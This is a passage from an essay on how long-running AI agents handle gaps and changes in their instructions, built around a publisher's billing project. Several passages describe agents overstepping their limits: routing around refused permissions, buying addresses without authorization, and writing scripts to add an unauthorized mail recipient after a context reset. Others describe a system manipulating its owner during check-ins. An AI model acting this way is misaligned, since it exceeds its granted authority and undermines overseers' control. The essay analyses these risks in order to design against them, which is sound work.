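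The same article offers some support for keeping the list short. Anthropic removed more than 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models and saw no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Some of the old rules guarded against mistakes that newer models rarely make, and were wrong in some situations. But coding evaluations, like the tests in the studies of instruction files, are weak evidence about rules like R4.

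Long lists can also lock in bad decisions. AI Engineer's write-up says that the early feature lists could run to hundreds of entries and force later sessions to carry out mistaken design choices. In a later system, which it described in March 2026, Anthropic had a planning agent keep its specification fairly general, because an early error in the technical details would spread to everything built from it. Two other agents then agreed on detailed criteria just before each stage of work, including 27 criteria for one part of a game editor. The publisher could likewise keep "customer records stay in the EU" in the catalog but leave out the data center's name, because the agent may have good reason to switch data centers.

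Outdated entries do the most harm where enforcement is strongest. An agent may sensibly question an old sentence in its prompt, but it can't send mail through an account that blocks the recipients. If the owner approves the launch on day 30 but forgets to lift the account's restriction, the seven-day reminders won't reach subscribers, and the system will either charge them without warning or, if it enforces R2, stop charging them.

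## What cannot be written down in advance

Version histories and invariant catalogs can preserve only what somebody has put into words. The publisher's file had no line on who pays for a gift subscription until the sample invoice prompted the question on day 25. The owner may have been careless, but four arguments from philosophy, economics and the study of programming suggest that even a careful owner would leave some gaps of this kind. Each argument explains the missing line differently, and what would have helped depends on the explanation.

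### Knowing more than one can say

In 1966 the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, for instance, but can't describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. Applied to a specification, the argument from tacit knowledge goes like this:

1. The owner judges the billing system partly by knowledge gained from running the magazine.
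2. The owner can apply some of this knowledge to a case but can't state it beforehand.
3. A specification contains only what somebody has stated.
4. So every specification leaves out part of what the owner judges by.

On this view, the owner knew all along how gifts should work and needed the invoice to bring that knowledge out.

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, took a similar view of software. Because programs have to change as demands change, he concluded that the main aim of programming is for programmers to build a theory of how the program solves the problem, rather than to produce program text. He described programmers who had a large program's documentation but still kept running into difficulties that its developers easily resolved.

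Naur says a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. The program may keep producing useful results, and its death becomes apparent only when someone asks for a change that nobody can handle intelligently. A compaction could have much the same effect on the publisher's system. The code would remain, but the agent might no longer know why it tied every charge to a reader, and this might first show when it has to implement the owner's decision about gifts.

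The argument is weak between its third and fourth steps, because people can pass on knowledge they can't state. Apprentices learn by watching, and language models learned grammar mostly from examples rather than stated rules. An agent that studied years of the owner's decisions might pick up standards the owner could never list. But the old billing records contain no gifts, so here the agent would have to rely on what it had learned elsewhere.

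### Contracts with gaps

Economists reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anything is impossible to put into words. Oliver Hart, who shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics, and others studied what happens when a contract doesn't cover a situation that later arises. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied this work to AI. They give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but the parties probably don't mean that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas. The general argument has four steps:

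1. Nobody can foresee every situation, and covering the foreseeable ones takes time.
2. People can't describe some conditions clearly, or can't check them at a reasonable cost.
3. So some situations will arise that the contract doesn't cover.
4. In those situations, the agent needs guidance from somewhere else.

Even when each omission from a specification is reasonable, together they can make a gap very likely. Suppose the owner could think of 50 unusual situations, each with an independent 4 percent chance of coming up during the project. At 15 minutes each, writing instructions for all of them would take more than 12 hours, and on average only two would be needed. But the chance that at least one comes up is 1 − 0.96^50, or about 87 percent.

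Law and custom fill many of these gaps when one person delegates to another. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot that earns rewards only for moving boxes across a room with a person whose contract is equally brief. If a vase appears in the way, the robot will knock it over, but the person will walk around it because she knows others would blame her for breaking it and might make her pay for it.

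"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" argues that writing all of a community's norms into a robot is as impossible as writing a complete contract. A robot carrying boxes might be right to break a vase in its path if the boxes hold medical equipment that patients urgently need, but not if those patients consider the vase sacred. The paper proposes that AI systems learn to predict how a community would judge an action in its context.

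Adding clauses can make matters worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a 1991 analysis by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which paying teachers by their students' test scores draws effort away from goals harder to measure, such as creative problem-solving. If the publisher's file had twenty tested lines about invoice layout and one untested line about treating readers fairly, the agent might likewise put most of its effort into layout.

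But parties sometimes leave a question open on purpose because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. The publisher's owner could probably make a better decision about gifts after seeing an invoice than on day 1.

Leaving questions open works only if the right person gets to settle them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the capacity to decide in practice. The owner has formal authority over gifts, but if the agent sends 500 gift invoices before anyone looks at one, the agent has had the real authority.

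### Rules for applying rules

Under R1, the agent must charge "subscribers". For a gift subscription, that could mean the buyer or the reader. The owner could add that the subscriber is whoever places the order, but if an assistant then orders a copy for her boss, the owner has to add another line to the file about ordering on someone else's behalf.

Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who learns to add two, writes the series correctly up to 1,000, and continues with 1,004 and 1,008, believing that he is doing the same as before. Saul Kripke made the puzzle more precise in 1982 with an invented operation, "quus", which gives the same result as "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If someone has only added smaller numbers, their past answers fit both operations. Similarly, the publisher's past use of "subscriber" fits both the person who pays for the magazine and the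 person who reads it, because until now they were the same person.

1. The words of a rule and its past applications fit more than one way of applying it to a new case.
2. A second rule could state which way is right, but the first premise is true of that rule too.
3. So adding rules never removes the need for judgment.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports a small example. Programmers were grading lists of names that a model had extracted from tweets, and the model had been told not to extract hashtags. One programmer took this to mean that a tweet with "#Nike" should not put Nike on the list, while another wanted Nike listed without the # sign. The software gave both the same automatic check, which looked for the # character and matched only the second programmer's grades.

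Wittgenstein's argument shows that a text can't determine how it is applied, but he did not conclude that rules are useless. Readers may still agree on how to apply a text. People who grew up with the same practices mostly continue a series in the same way without interpreting anything, and they would call 1,004 a mistake. Clarifications also help in practice. If each one settled 80 percent of the remaining doubtful cases, three would leave less than 1 percent unsettled. That may be too optimistic when a clarification introduces new words to argue about, as "places the order" does.

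### Wishes that don't exist yet

The first three arguments are compatible with the owner having wanted something about gifts from the start. The argument from undecided intent denies it:

1. A specification, a question or an inference can capture a wish only if the person has one.
2. On some questions, people form a wish only when they see a case.
3. Some of those cases come into existence only through the work.
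4. So before the work starts, there is nothing to capture on those questions.

*Beyond expert users* (2026) draws on psychological research from the 1990s to argue that people construct preferences through interaction, influenced by what they encounter and learn. It points out that researchers usually model users as experts who can answer any question about what they want. Under that assumption, an agent does best by asking the user many questions at the start.

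*DiscoverLLM* (2026) separates two cases. In one, a person has a general direction that becomes concrete once the assistant shows some options. In the other, the person starts with no direction, and the assistant has more influence over what they end up wanting.

The question of who pays for a gift probably belongs to the first case. A defender of written specifications could say that the owner would always have answered "the giver", however anyone phrased the question, and that a good model could have predicted this on day 1. That seems right, so the invoice is a weaker example of undecided intent than it first appears.

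A better example is what happens when the gift runs out after a year. The agent could charge the giver again, offer the reader a subscription, or let the gift lapse. The owner might choose the first after seeing a revenue forecast and the third after reading a complaint from a giver who hadn't expected a second charge. If the answer depends on what the owner sees first, the owner has no existing preference for the agent to predict. The agent can only predict how the owner will respond to what it shows them, and by choosing what to show, it partly makes the decision.

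### Criteria that change during grading

The best-known evidence for the second premise comes from Shankar and colleagues. They recruited nine practitioners who had built products with language models and gave them EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automatic checks for a model's output. The supplied task was to extract up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. Participants had up to 40 minutes to choose criteria, mark outputs as good or bad, and examine how well the checks matched their marks.

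Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded. They wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants, for example, first required every extracted name to be a proper noun, then wanted to require this of only most names. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helps them work out their criteria. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. Another twice gave an output a bad mark just to be consistent with earlier marks.

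The sample was small, and the researchers chose the task. People probably have fewer settled wishes about someone else's tweets than about their own business. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw. The sessions were too short to test this. The publisher's owner does have a stake in the result, as did the customers on the government project, who discovered many of the changes they needed only during acceptance testing.

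In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) later found criteria drift in two other fields, nutrition and mathematics teaching. Experts and ordinary users wrote criteria for a model's answers, first from the prompt alone and then after reading the answers. Experts often wrote theirs from the prompt alone, so experience may leave fewer questions to settle after seeing a result.

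After seeing the output, the experts, ordinary users and language models in the study all tended to write criteria about features it contained. Szymanski and colleagues warn that relying only on models at this stage could reinforce errors in the output. People face some of the same danger. The participants who relaxed "all proper nouns" to "most" may have discovered what they wanted, or they may have lowered their standards to what the model could manage. An owner who has looked at twenty invoices addressed to readers might improve the layout and never ask who should receive them.

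People's judgments can also change when what they want has not. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, and included one identical idea in both rounds without telling the participants. Agreement between each person's two ratings of that idea was only moderate, at 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could be due to chance.

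The weight the researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change measurably. By the study's estimate, one person's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that their view had really changed. The word "drifts" in the title may therefore be too strong, since much of the variation could be noise around stable priorities. If the publisher's owner likes a sample invoice on day 1 and finds it mediocre on day 24, the agent shouldn't conclude that the specification is out of date.

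Recording how settled a wish is would help. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), a review of 198 papers on interactive AI systems, found that current systems almost never distinguish tentative preferences from committed intentions. If someone had asked about gifts on day 1 and the owner had replied "the reader, I suppose", the file would probably have listed that guess as firmly as R4.

### Writing for a colleague and for an AI

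People already adjust their instructions to how much they expect the recipient to fill in. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals at their own institution, all with extensive experience of long-running AI tools, to choose a project that would take a few months. Participants had 20 minutes to write each of two specifications for the project, one for a human colleague and one for an AI.

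The specifications for the AI averaged 346 words, compared with 175 for the colleague. Both kinds usually covered the project's purpose, goals and milestones. Participants gave the colleague a direction and left the route open, which Petridis and colleagues compare to handing over a compass. They gave the AI "railway tracks": all 16 prescribed the outputs in detail, half named the sources to use, and many added points at which the AI had to stop and report.

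One participant, who was planning a home renovation, directed the AI to the city's building and planning departments. He would have given a person only the first two paragraphs of his instructions, because anyone who didn't know to ask the planning department would be the wrong person to hire. Another participant feared that an AI told to "use a database" would pick a powerful one that was very hard to maintain, but expected a colleague to work out the unstated requirements.

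This fits the account of incomplete contracts well, since participants relied on shared background with people and tried to replace it with text for the AI. But the difference in length reflects more than distrust. Participants also kept the human version short to spare their colleague's attention, and assumed the AI could read any amount without getting tired or offended.

Nobody carried out the specifications, so the study shows what experienced users believe about AI, not whether the longer instructions work better. Participants had Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 in mind, and newer models may deserve more trust.

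Several participants were unhappy with their own railway tracks. One said that people often don't know clearly what they want at the start, and another disliked how final a long list of instructions felt. Petridis and colleagues suggest having the AI produce rough drafts and a miniature run of the whole project before the real work, but they haven't tested this. If the publisher's agent had billed one imaginary customer of each kind on day 3, the question about gifts would have come up 22 days earlier.

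### What a capable model can fill in

One objection to all four arguments is that language models have learned from so much human writing that they may already share most of the background people rely on to understand one another. A current model would presumably walk around the vase, and it would probably guess that the giver of a gift pays for it. If the agent would fill the gaps as the owner would, it doesn't matter that the owner can't state every standard or that the file doesn't define "subscriber".

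*AcCoRD* (2026) provides some evidence on how far this goes. It tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on 100 shopping tasks and 100 travel bookings, with a language model playing the user. Some wishes existed from the start but were missing from the first request. Others formed only when the agent mentioned a relevant feature, such as a flight that includes a meal. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest model in the test, received these average scores, where 1 means fully satisfied:

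| The user's wish | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Firm but unstated | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible and unstated | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Impossible, so the user has to accept an alternative | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Formed only when the agent mentions a feature | 0.23 | 0.65 |

The models handled ordinary gaps fairly well, and not only by asking the user. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.71 on firm but unstated wishes in shopping, although it sent the user no messages in at least half of the runs it completed. Some of that score is probably luck, since a product can happen to fit a budget or a diet, but some may be sensible inference.

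The low shopping score in the last row partly reflects the design of the test. The simulated user deflected general questions and revealed such a wish only if the agent named the exact feature. A real shopper would be more forthcoming. The agent also had more than a million products to look through, compared with about 14 options of each kind in travel. Still, prompting the models to consider their uncertainty about the user's preferences did not reliably help.

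An agent can't use shared background knowledge to work out that R3 exists because of one client's contract, or that the owner once tried a gift scheme and dropped it after complaints. Someone has to tell it such private facts or give it access to the records. A better model also can't discover a wish the owner hasn't formed yet, though it can make a good guess and show the owner an example early.

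### The stated goal as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) has a more formal answer to gaps in a specification. In its terms, a reward function gives a score to what an agent does. The designer has a true reward function, r*, but writes down an imperfect one, r̃, while thinking of a particular setting, M. The agent shouldn't simply maximize r̃. It should ask which true goals would have led a sensible designer to write r̃ for that setting:

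P(r* | r̃, M) ∝ P(r̃ | r*, M) × P(r*)

The left side is the probability that r* is the true goal, given the stated goal r̃. The right side multiplies the probability that the designer would write r̃ if r* were the true goal by the prior probability of r*. The agent then plans to avoid situations that are good under some plausible goals but not others.

Suppose the publisher's agent considers two possible goals, "charge whoever pays for the order" and "charge whoever reads the magazine", and general knowledge makes the first 90 percent likely. On day 1 the owner was thinking of ordinary subscriptions, where the same person pays and reads, so "charge subscribers" would have been equally natural to write under either goal. The instruction is therefore no evidence about who should be charged for a gift subscription, and the agent should remain 90 percent sure that the giver pays. Someone who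 took "subscriber" literally to mean the reader would be certain and wrong. Since the agent still has a 10 percent doubt, it could draft the invoices but not send them.

An agent that avoided every uncertain situation would hardly get anything done, because a file leaves out so much. For example, if the agent never charged anyone for gifts, it would be giving those magazines away.

The method also assumes that there is a true goal to infer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states that the designer knows the true reward function implicitly. That fits tacit knowledge well, but not undecided intent. An agent could instead estimate what the owner will eventually decide about renewals, but it could make that estimate come true by influencing the decision through how it presents the options.

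### When several people give the instructions

Inference also runs out when the people in charge disagree. Suppose the owner, the sales director and the accountant rank the three ways of handling a gift that has run out:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | charge the giver | offer to the reader | let it lapse |
| Sales director | offer to the reader | let it lapse | charge the giver |
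| Accountant | let it lapse | charge the giver | offer to the reader |

Two of the three prefer charging the giver to making the reader an offer, two prefer an offer to a lapse, and two prefer a lapse to charging the giver. Whatever the agent does, a majority would prefer something else. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while also respecting unanimous preferences, comparing any two options only by how people rank those two, and not simply copying one person's ranking.

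Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that a group has to judge collectively which values to pursue, so an AI system will inevitably be misaligned with some people's values. A company can avoid much of the difficulty by letting one person decide, which Arrow's last condition rules out. The file could state that the owner's word is final on billing, and the agent would then treat the other two as advisers. If the magazine had two owners with equal shares and opposite views on renewals, the agent could predict both answers perfectly and still not know what to do.

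## When a long-running agent should check back

An agent that works for weeks has to check back with the owner now and then, because some questions are ones only the owner can settle. If it checks back too rarely, it may spend days building something nobody wants anymore, but checking back too often may save the owner little or no work.

### How often to confirm the goal

Suppose an agent checks back every T hours, and each check uses c units of resources. Suppose also that relevant changes occur r times per hour of work on average, and that each hour the agent works after an unnoticed change wastes w units.

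1. Checks cost c/T per hour.
2. If rT is small, the chance that a change arrives between two checks is about rT.
3. On average the change comes halfway through the interval, so the agent wastes T/2 hours of work, worth wT/2.
4. The expected waste per interval is rT × wT/2, which is rwT/2 per hour.

The total cost per hour is therefore

c/T + rwT/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

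T = √(2c/(rw))

Let c be 0.25, meaning 15 minutes of the owner's time, and let r be 0.02, or one change in 50 hours. If an hour of wasted work is as bad as an hour of the owner's time, w is 1 and the best interval is √(0.5/0.02), or 5 hours. If changes come four times as often, the best interval falls to 2.5 hours.

The owner doesn't need to know r precisely. The loss is 0.1 per hour of work with checks every 5 hours, and only 0.125 with checks every 2.5 or every 10 hours. A wasted hour of an agent's time is also probably worth much less than an hour of the owner's. With w at 0.1, the best interval is about 16 hours.

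*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents what seems to be the closest published model, though it deals with the agent's mistakes rather than the user's changes of mind. The model weighs the time a user spends confirming work against the time needed to find and correct a mistake and redo the later steps. A program places the checks by working backward from the end of the task.

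In a test with 48 people and a simulated agent, these checks cut average task time from 265 to 229 seconds compared with a single check at the end, and 81 percent of participants preferred them. They cut the time by about 29 percent when the mistake came early, but increased it by 4.5 percent when it came late. The tasks lasted only a few minutes, and the model assumes a clear difference between right and wrong results. Both limits matter when the work lasts a month and the owner is still deciding what is right.

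### Where the formula fails

The formula applies when losses build up hour by hour, but a mistaken email to 40,000 subscribers does all its damage at once. Before such a step, the agent should compare the time a check would take with the expected loss. If the damage from a mistaken mailing would be equivalent to losing 200 hours, a 15-minute check is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds 0.25/200, or one in 800, provided the check would catch it.

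It also assumes that asking reveals the change. If the agent had asked on day 20 whether the goal was still right, the owner would have said yes, because the question about gifts came up only with the sample invoice on day 25. When intent is undecided, asking without showing a result takes up the owner's time and uncovers nothing.

Finally, the formula assumes that the owner reads what the agent sends. If each check has an independent chance q of revealing a change, the cost per hour becomes

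c/T + rwT(1/q − 1/2)

When q falls from 1 to 0.5, the best interval between checks in the example drops from 5 hours to 2.9. The formula therefore calls for more frequent checks when the owner is less attentive, and these are likely to reduce the owner's attention further.

### Approving without reading

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them, automatic approval to 80, and uninformative prompts to 31. Some users had switched on a mode that allows every action to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. Because the sample includes only reports of problems, it can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong.

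Reading the prompts may not help much either. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. "Send message to list 7" looks harmless to an owner who doesn't know that list 7 contains every subscriber.

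A long record of approvals is weak evidence of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep the work moving. It also notes that agents are designed to look for another route when a user refuses permission. If the owner blocks one mail command because the launch isn't ready, the agent might try another unless it understands the reason. Careless approvals may also go unnoticed, since only 20 percent of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) logged or audited what their agents did.

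One remedy is for the agent to ask about a whole plan instead of each command. The publisher's agent could send a single request with the mailing's date, number of recipients and text. Another is to ask only about actions with serious consequences. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* argues that when every action needs the same verification, people sensibly grant broad permission so that the interruptions stop.

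### Asking when something happens

Instead of watching the clock, an agent can check back when particular events occur. Four such triggers follow from the ways in which the formula fails and from the earlier case for recording reasons:

| Trigger | In the publisher's project | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| An irreversible step is next | The agent is about to email subscribers | Days of reversible work on the wrong billing plan |
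| The task changes character | The agent moves from rebuilding billing to winning back lapsed readers | A change of mind within the original task |
| A recorded reason lapses | The client behind R3 cancels | Rules whose reasons nobody recorded |
| A sample result is ready | The first gift invoice | Effects that take months to appear |

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, sets out a broader framework that distinguishes continuous, periodic and event-triggered monitoring. It lists events that should prompt a delegator to reconsider, including a change in the task, a failed check on an intermediate product and an overspent budget. The response depends mainly on whether the work is reversible. If reversible work fails, the system may automatically hand it to another agent, but a failure in critical, irreversible work should stop the job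 or go to a person.

The framework also proposes permissions that last only as long as the immediate task. At certain points in a chain of agents, an agent would have to either accept liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person for renewed authority. Tomašev and colleagues warn that too many requests would lead people to approve them by habit. The paper reports no experiment. A change in the task can also act as a trigger only if someone tells the system about it.

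*When One Task Becomes Another* (Soto, November 2026) proposes that an agent get renewed authorization from outside itself when the character of its task changes. An agent can keep a legitimate goal and still invent workarounds that exceed the authority it received for the original task. If many of the publisher's reminders bounced, for example, the agent might start buying current addresses from a data broker. It would still be working toward R2, but the owner never agreed to the purchase. Soto wants the surrounding system to decide whether the new action is permitted, because an agent intent on finishing is poorly placed to judge.

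Recognizing the transition can be difficult. Software can easily detect a new supplier, a new database or a first message to outsiders. It would have more trouble detecting that an agent with permission to read customer records had switched from using them to test invoices to ranking readers by income. A language model making that judgment may miss the transition just as the agent did.

A compaction is easier to detect. Zava (2026), in *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks*, recommends reloading the task and its scope before the agent uses another tool. Zava cites an October 2026 OpenAI report about an agent that took up an unrelated, malicious email task after a context reset. The agent wrote scripts to add an unauthorized recipient but never ran them. Reloading R4 on day 20 would have taken none of the owner's time, because the file was still correct.

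The Decentralized Identity Foundation argues that a permission should end when its justification does, however long it was meant to last. This principle suits permissions better than restrictions. If the reason for letting the agent read customer records disappears, withdrawing access is usually safe. But the agent should still ask before dropping a restriction such as R3, even when the reason for it has disappeared.

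None of the four triggers responds directly to the owner's decision on day 10 to choose annual plans and tell only the sales staff. A sample invoice might have reminded the owner to tell the agent, but only once the invoice was ready. Regular checks are therefore still worthwhile, but they can be less frequent. If triggers caught three-quarters of the changes in the 5-hour example, r for the remaining changes would fall to 0.005 and the best interval would be 10 hours.

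### Whether agents notice what is missing

An agent could also check back whenever it finds a gap in its instructions. To test this, *LHAW* (2026) removes information about the goal, the constraints, the inputs or the context from long tasks. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, used 84 of these incomplete tasks to measure when an answer is still useful. They stopped the agents from asking and supplied the missing information at set points in the work. The table shows the share of cases in which an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts when the goal had been unclear:

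| When the agent learned the goal | Short tool-use tasks | Code repair |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 83% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 86% |
| 30% | 50% | 81% |
| 50% | 44% | 67% |
| 70% | 39% | 81% |
| 90% | 39% | 71% |
| Never | 40% | 46% |

An explanation of the goal lost most of its value between 10 and 30 percent of the way through the tool-use tasks, but in code repair it helped even near the end. The paper's abstract says that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none, which the code-repair results contradict. Those results may overstate the value of late answers, because some repairs needed only one action, and every "later" answer in those cases arrived after that action. Each column is also based on only about 20 combinations of task and model.

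Gulati and colleagues then let three models ask questions in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43 percent of the way through for GPT-5.2 and 50 percent for Claude. GPT-5.2 asked more specific questions, such as whether "quarter" meant a financial or calendar quarter, but it succeeded in 3 percent of sessions, compared with 11 percent for Claude. With so few successes, the comparison is weak evidence of whose questions were better.

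*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in 20,160 runs. When the goal was ambiguous or missing, the share of tasks completed fell by 57.2 percentage points. When the constraints were ambiguous or missing, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that met the constraints fell by 73.0 points. Some of that drop was unavoidable, because the grader also enforced rules that nobody had told the agent.

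Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues took every run in which an agent asked a question and replaced its result with that agent's average on the fully specified task. By this estimate, asking would fix much of the unfinished work but leave most of the broken constraints. Asking can improve only the runs in which the agent asks. If it asks in 10 percent of runs, and full information would raise success in those runs by 70 percentage points, the overall gain is 7 points.

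An agent can finish a job without noticing that it is missing a rule, whereas an unclear goal tends to leave it stuck and give it a reason to ask. After the compaction on day 20, the publisher's agent sees nothing to ask about, so R4 needs protection that doesn't depend on the agent having doubts.

### When asking changes the answer

A check can cause the change it reveals, but the formula treats every such change as one that was already there. For example, "I've set gifts to renew automatically, as most publishers do. Is that all right?" will probably get more yeses than a neutral list of three options.

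*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when an AI system can influence the wishes it is supposed to satisfy. In its model, the reward function depends on the person's state of mind, θ, which the system's actions can alter. The same action can score well under one θ and badly under another, and the model alone doesn't determine which θ should be used to judge it.

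In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. By his original standards, the first showing scores −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later showing at +100. A system that maximizes Bob's satisfaction, as he judges it at each moment, will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Planning fewer steps ahead doesn't solve the problem in general, because the gain from clickbait is immediate and the loss of trust comes later.

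An agent trained to win approval could learn to manipulate the owner during check-ins, even if no one intended it to. For example, it might show the owner a flattering revenue forecast just before asking about renewals. More frequent check-ins would then give it more opportunities to manipulate the owner.

### When a changed wish is the person's own

Carroll and colleagues also describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Some time later she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. Respecting her present wish means ignoring the earlier one, which she made for exactly this occasion. The paper compares eight standards for judging what a system does in such cases:

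| Judge the system by | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| What the person wants at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to satisfy |
| What the person wants at the end | Permits any influence the person later endorses |
| What the person wanted at the start | Ignores what the person has learned since |
| What the person would have wanted without the system | Gives no credit for wishes the system helped improve |
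| What the person wants at each moment, if the system leaves the development of those wishes unchanged | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| What the person wants now, looking one step ahead | Still allows clickbait and limits planning |
| One set of wishes chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it |
| Whether every possible version of the person likes the result at least as well as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

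Even following a person's original wish can lead to influence they come to regret. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life. A system that served his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight standards either invites unwanted influence or is too cautious. They still expect acceptable compromises to be possible, since people manage to help one another without a theory of changing selves.

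Most changes in the publisher's project don't raise this problem. For example, the agent had no part in the switch to annual plans, and the owner had never asked it to resist such a change, so the owner's new wish should count.

Deciding what to do when a gift subscription runs out is harder, because there is no original wish to follow. It hardly helps to ask what the owner would have wanted without the agent, because the owner might never have thought about it if the agent hadn't asked.

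The owner could instead say in advance what kinds of influence are welcome. Carroll and colleagues suggest that letting people express preferences about how their own preferences change might better capture which influence is legitimate, although their model can't represent this directly. The publisher's owner might write, "Whenever you recommend an option, show me the best case against it." The agent would then present the revenue forecast with a giver's complaint about the second charge. If the owner's answer still depended on which the agent showed first, the agent could record the answer as tentative and ask again before the first gift expires.

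A wish that survives this test is more likely to be the owner's own. But Alice might still want the fast food after hearing every argument against it, and the test wouldn't settle whether her assistant should order it.
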